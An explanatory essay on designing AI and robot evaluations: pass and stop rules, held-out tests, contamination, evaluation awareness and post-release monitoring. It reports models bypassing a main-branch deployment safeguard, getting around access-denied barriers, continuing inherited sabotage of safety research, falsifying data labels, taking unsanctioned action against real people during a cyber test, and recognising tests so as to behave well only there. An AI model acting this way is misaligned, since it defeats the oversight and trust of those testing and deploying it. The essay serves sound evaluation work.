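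A targeted search can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because it covers only what the testers thought of or what their search method could reach. In one of OpenAI's targeted tests, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal of a command. But in the simulation of everyday coding tasks, the model rewrote a script to make an exception to a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main branch of the code. OpenAI cautions that a result of zero in its targeted tests does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

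Evaluators can also start a test partway through a failure. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), four Claude models worked as research assistants in 297 simulated scenarios, and none sabotaged the research unprompted. The institute then gave the models a work history in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. This second test revealed a difference between the models that the first did not, but it is less direct evidence of how they would behave in deployment, where they may never inherit such a history.

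As testers search harder for failures, their tests may become less like deployment. In November 2025, UK AISI said a key next step for its methods was to search for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic. Trained adversaries do this kind of search in games, where any legal move is realistic. If a search finds an ambiguous failure, such as a bad action that could be a misunderstanding, the tester can run many variations of the same case to see whether the failure persists. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists this as a research problem.

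### Fix the pass and stop rules before the first run

A team should write down what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept before it sees the results. Once it has seen them, it can usually find a reason not to count an awkward failure.

To support the claim that the robot hurts fewer than one customer in 1,000, the team could require 2,995 injury-free trials with instrumented dummies. But a robot with a true injury rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the claimed limit, would pass only 55% of the time. If the team allows one injury, it needs 4,742 trials for the same confidence, but that robot would pass 75% of the time. The team has to weigh the extra trials against the risk of rejecting a good robot.

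The rules should also state when testing ends. A team that keeps checking its results and stops as soon as they look good will draw false conclusions more often. With a standard test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, checking five times at equal intervals raises the rate to about 14%. The team can instead fix the number of trials, or stop when the estimate is precise enough, whether or not the result is favorable. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running language-model tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

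Some tests can do harm, so the team also needs a rule for ending a test immediately and a person with the authority to end it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute's security team discovered this after noticing unusual data transfers.

Before the main run, the team should confirm that a bad robot, such as one with a deliberately weakened grip, fails the evaluation and that good robots pass. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues measured both kinds of error by planting faults in simulated users. They set each measure's threshold so that it accepted 5% of the groups of simulated users who favoured one agent. At that threshold, the best earlier measure accepted only 10% of the normal groups, while their new one accepted 98%.

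### Keep a test that nobody has optimised against

A test loses value when developers use it to choose between models. If the pass mark is 83% over 400 trials, a model with a true success rate of 80% has about a 7% chance of passing by luck. If the team tries ten such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about half. Testing the chosen model on new trials removes this effect.

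New trials of the same test do not help if developers have used its contents to guide training. Suppose the robot fails when customers hold umbrellas, so the engineers add umbrellas to its training. The robot now passes that part of the test, but it may still fail when customers hold walking sticks, which the test never included. Because the engineers are training the robot for the test, its score rises faster than its performance in the city.

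The remedy is a final test with kinds of situations that the developers have not seen. The team should use it once for the release decision, then move it into development and build another, which adds work to every release. It is a warning sign if a model does much better on the old test than on the new one after the evaluators adjust for any difference in difficulty.

OpenAI built two of its tests after GPT-6 Astra had finished training. In one, the model runs into a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-6 Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rate cannot come from training on this test, although training may have included similar situations.

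A test can also leak into training by accident, if its questions or answers appear in the training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark on exploiting known software flaws. Because of concern about such contamination, OpenAI built another version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Like this one, new tests are often small. A score of 50% on 20 cases has a standard error of 11 points, so only large differences between models would be convincing.

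### Treat the test as another environment

A test site differs from the city too. Volunteers know the robot is being tested, and an engineer is standing by. If those differences affect behaviour, the test doesn't fully match deployment, and the team should list and vary them like any other change. For instance, it could repeat some trials with the engineer out of sight.

Language models add a further difficulty, because they can sometimes tell that they are in a test. The developers' own documents from 2026 report this repeatedly:

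- In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models, was 0.76%.
- Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's test runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, according to OpenAI's system card.
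- In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness significant and adds that the model does not always put this awareness into words.
- For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more spoken awareness than in earlier models.

UK AISI also found that every model in its sabotage study could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real deployment data when asked to, though this doesn't show that the models were thinking about the difference during the test. Models may also be most aware of being tested in the scenarios where that awareness would most distort the results. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests,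 with the highest rates in scenarios such as resisting shutdown.

#### What recognition does to the inference

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would take a forbidden action in 1% of real cases, and an 80% chance that it never would. If the model behaves the same way in tests as in real cases, zero failures in 299 trials lowers the first probability from 20% to 1.2%.

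Now suppose a model of the bad kind has a 50% chance of recognising every test and behaving well there. Seeing zero failures then lowers the probability that the model is bad from 20% to only 11.6%. Even a million clean trials could not bring it below 11.1%, because extra trials cannot rule out a model that behaves well only in tests. Making the tests more realistic would help more than running more of them.

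In one test, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo judged that low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model showed high rates of awareness that it was being tested and the testing period was short. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, evaluators can treat the test much like one it saw in training.

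A model that recognizes a simulation can also look worse than it is, if it acts carelessly because it thinks nothing is real. UK AISI notes that if GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly judged them to be simulated, the attacks would be much weaker evidence about what it would do in reality. But models can be wrong about whether they are in a simulation. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

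After UK AISI's July incident, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers did not yet know to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

#### What an evaluator can do about it

Tests built from real tasks are harder to distinguish from deployment. OpenAI checked its coding simulation by showing another model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. The model wrongly chose the simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

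Evaluators can also compare runs with and without signs that the model is aware of being tested. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned being in a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, but awareness the models did not mention still might. The remaining tasks may also differ from those left out.

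### Monitor after release

Deployment is the only environment guaranteed to contain the real mix of situations, so the evaluation should continue there. A staged release limits the harm while evidence builds up. At 100 collections a day, one district would take about a month to supply 2,995 collections.

The team should keep measuring the true objective on a random sample. It can also use an automated monitor to flag serious failures, but someone has to review the flags. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 collections involve a serious failure, and the monitor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would get about 108 flags, of which 8 are real, and would miss the other 2 failures unless a customer complained or a random check found them.

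OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant computing power. It also found that this model's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. A monitor that flags nothing is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for the earlier model, and developers need to retest their monitors with each new release.

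Before release, the team should decide what result would make it restrict the robot or return to an earlier version. It should also keep recording the conditions used in its forecast, because they help explain a fall in performance. If the share of late customers rises from 40% to 50%, the forecast drops from 59.4% to 50.5%. A measured success rate near 50% would then fit the forecast, and the team could work on the robot's timing. A rate of 35% would mean something else had changed, and the team would have to go back to its list.
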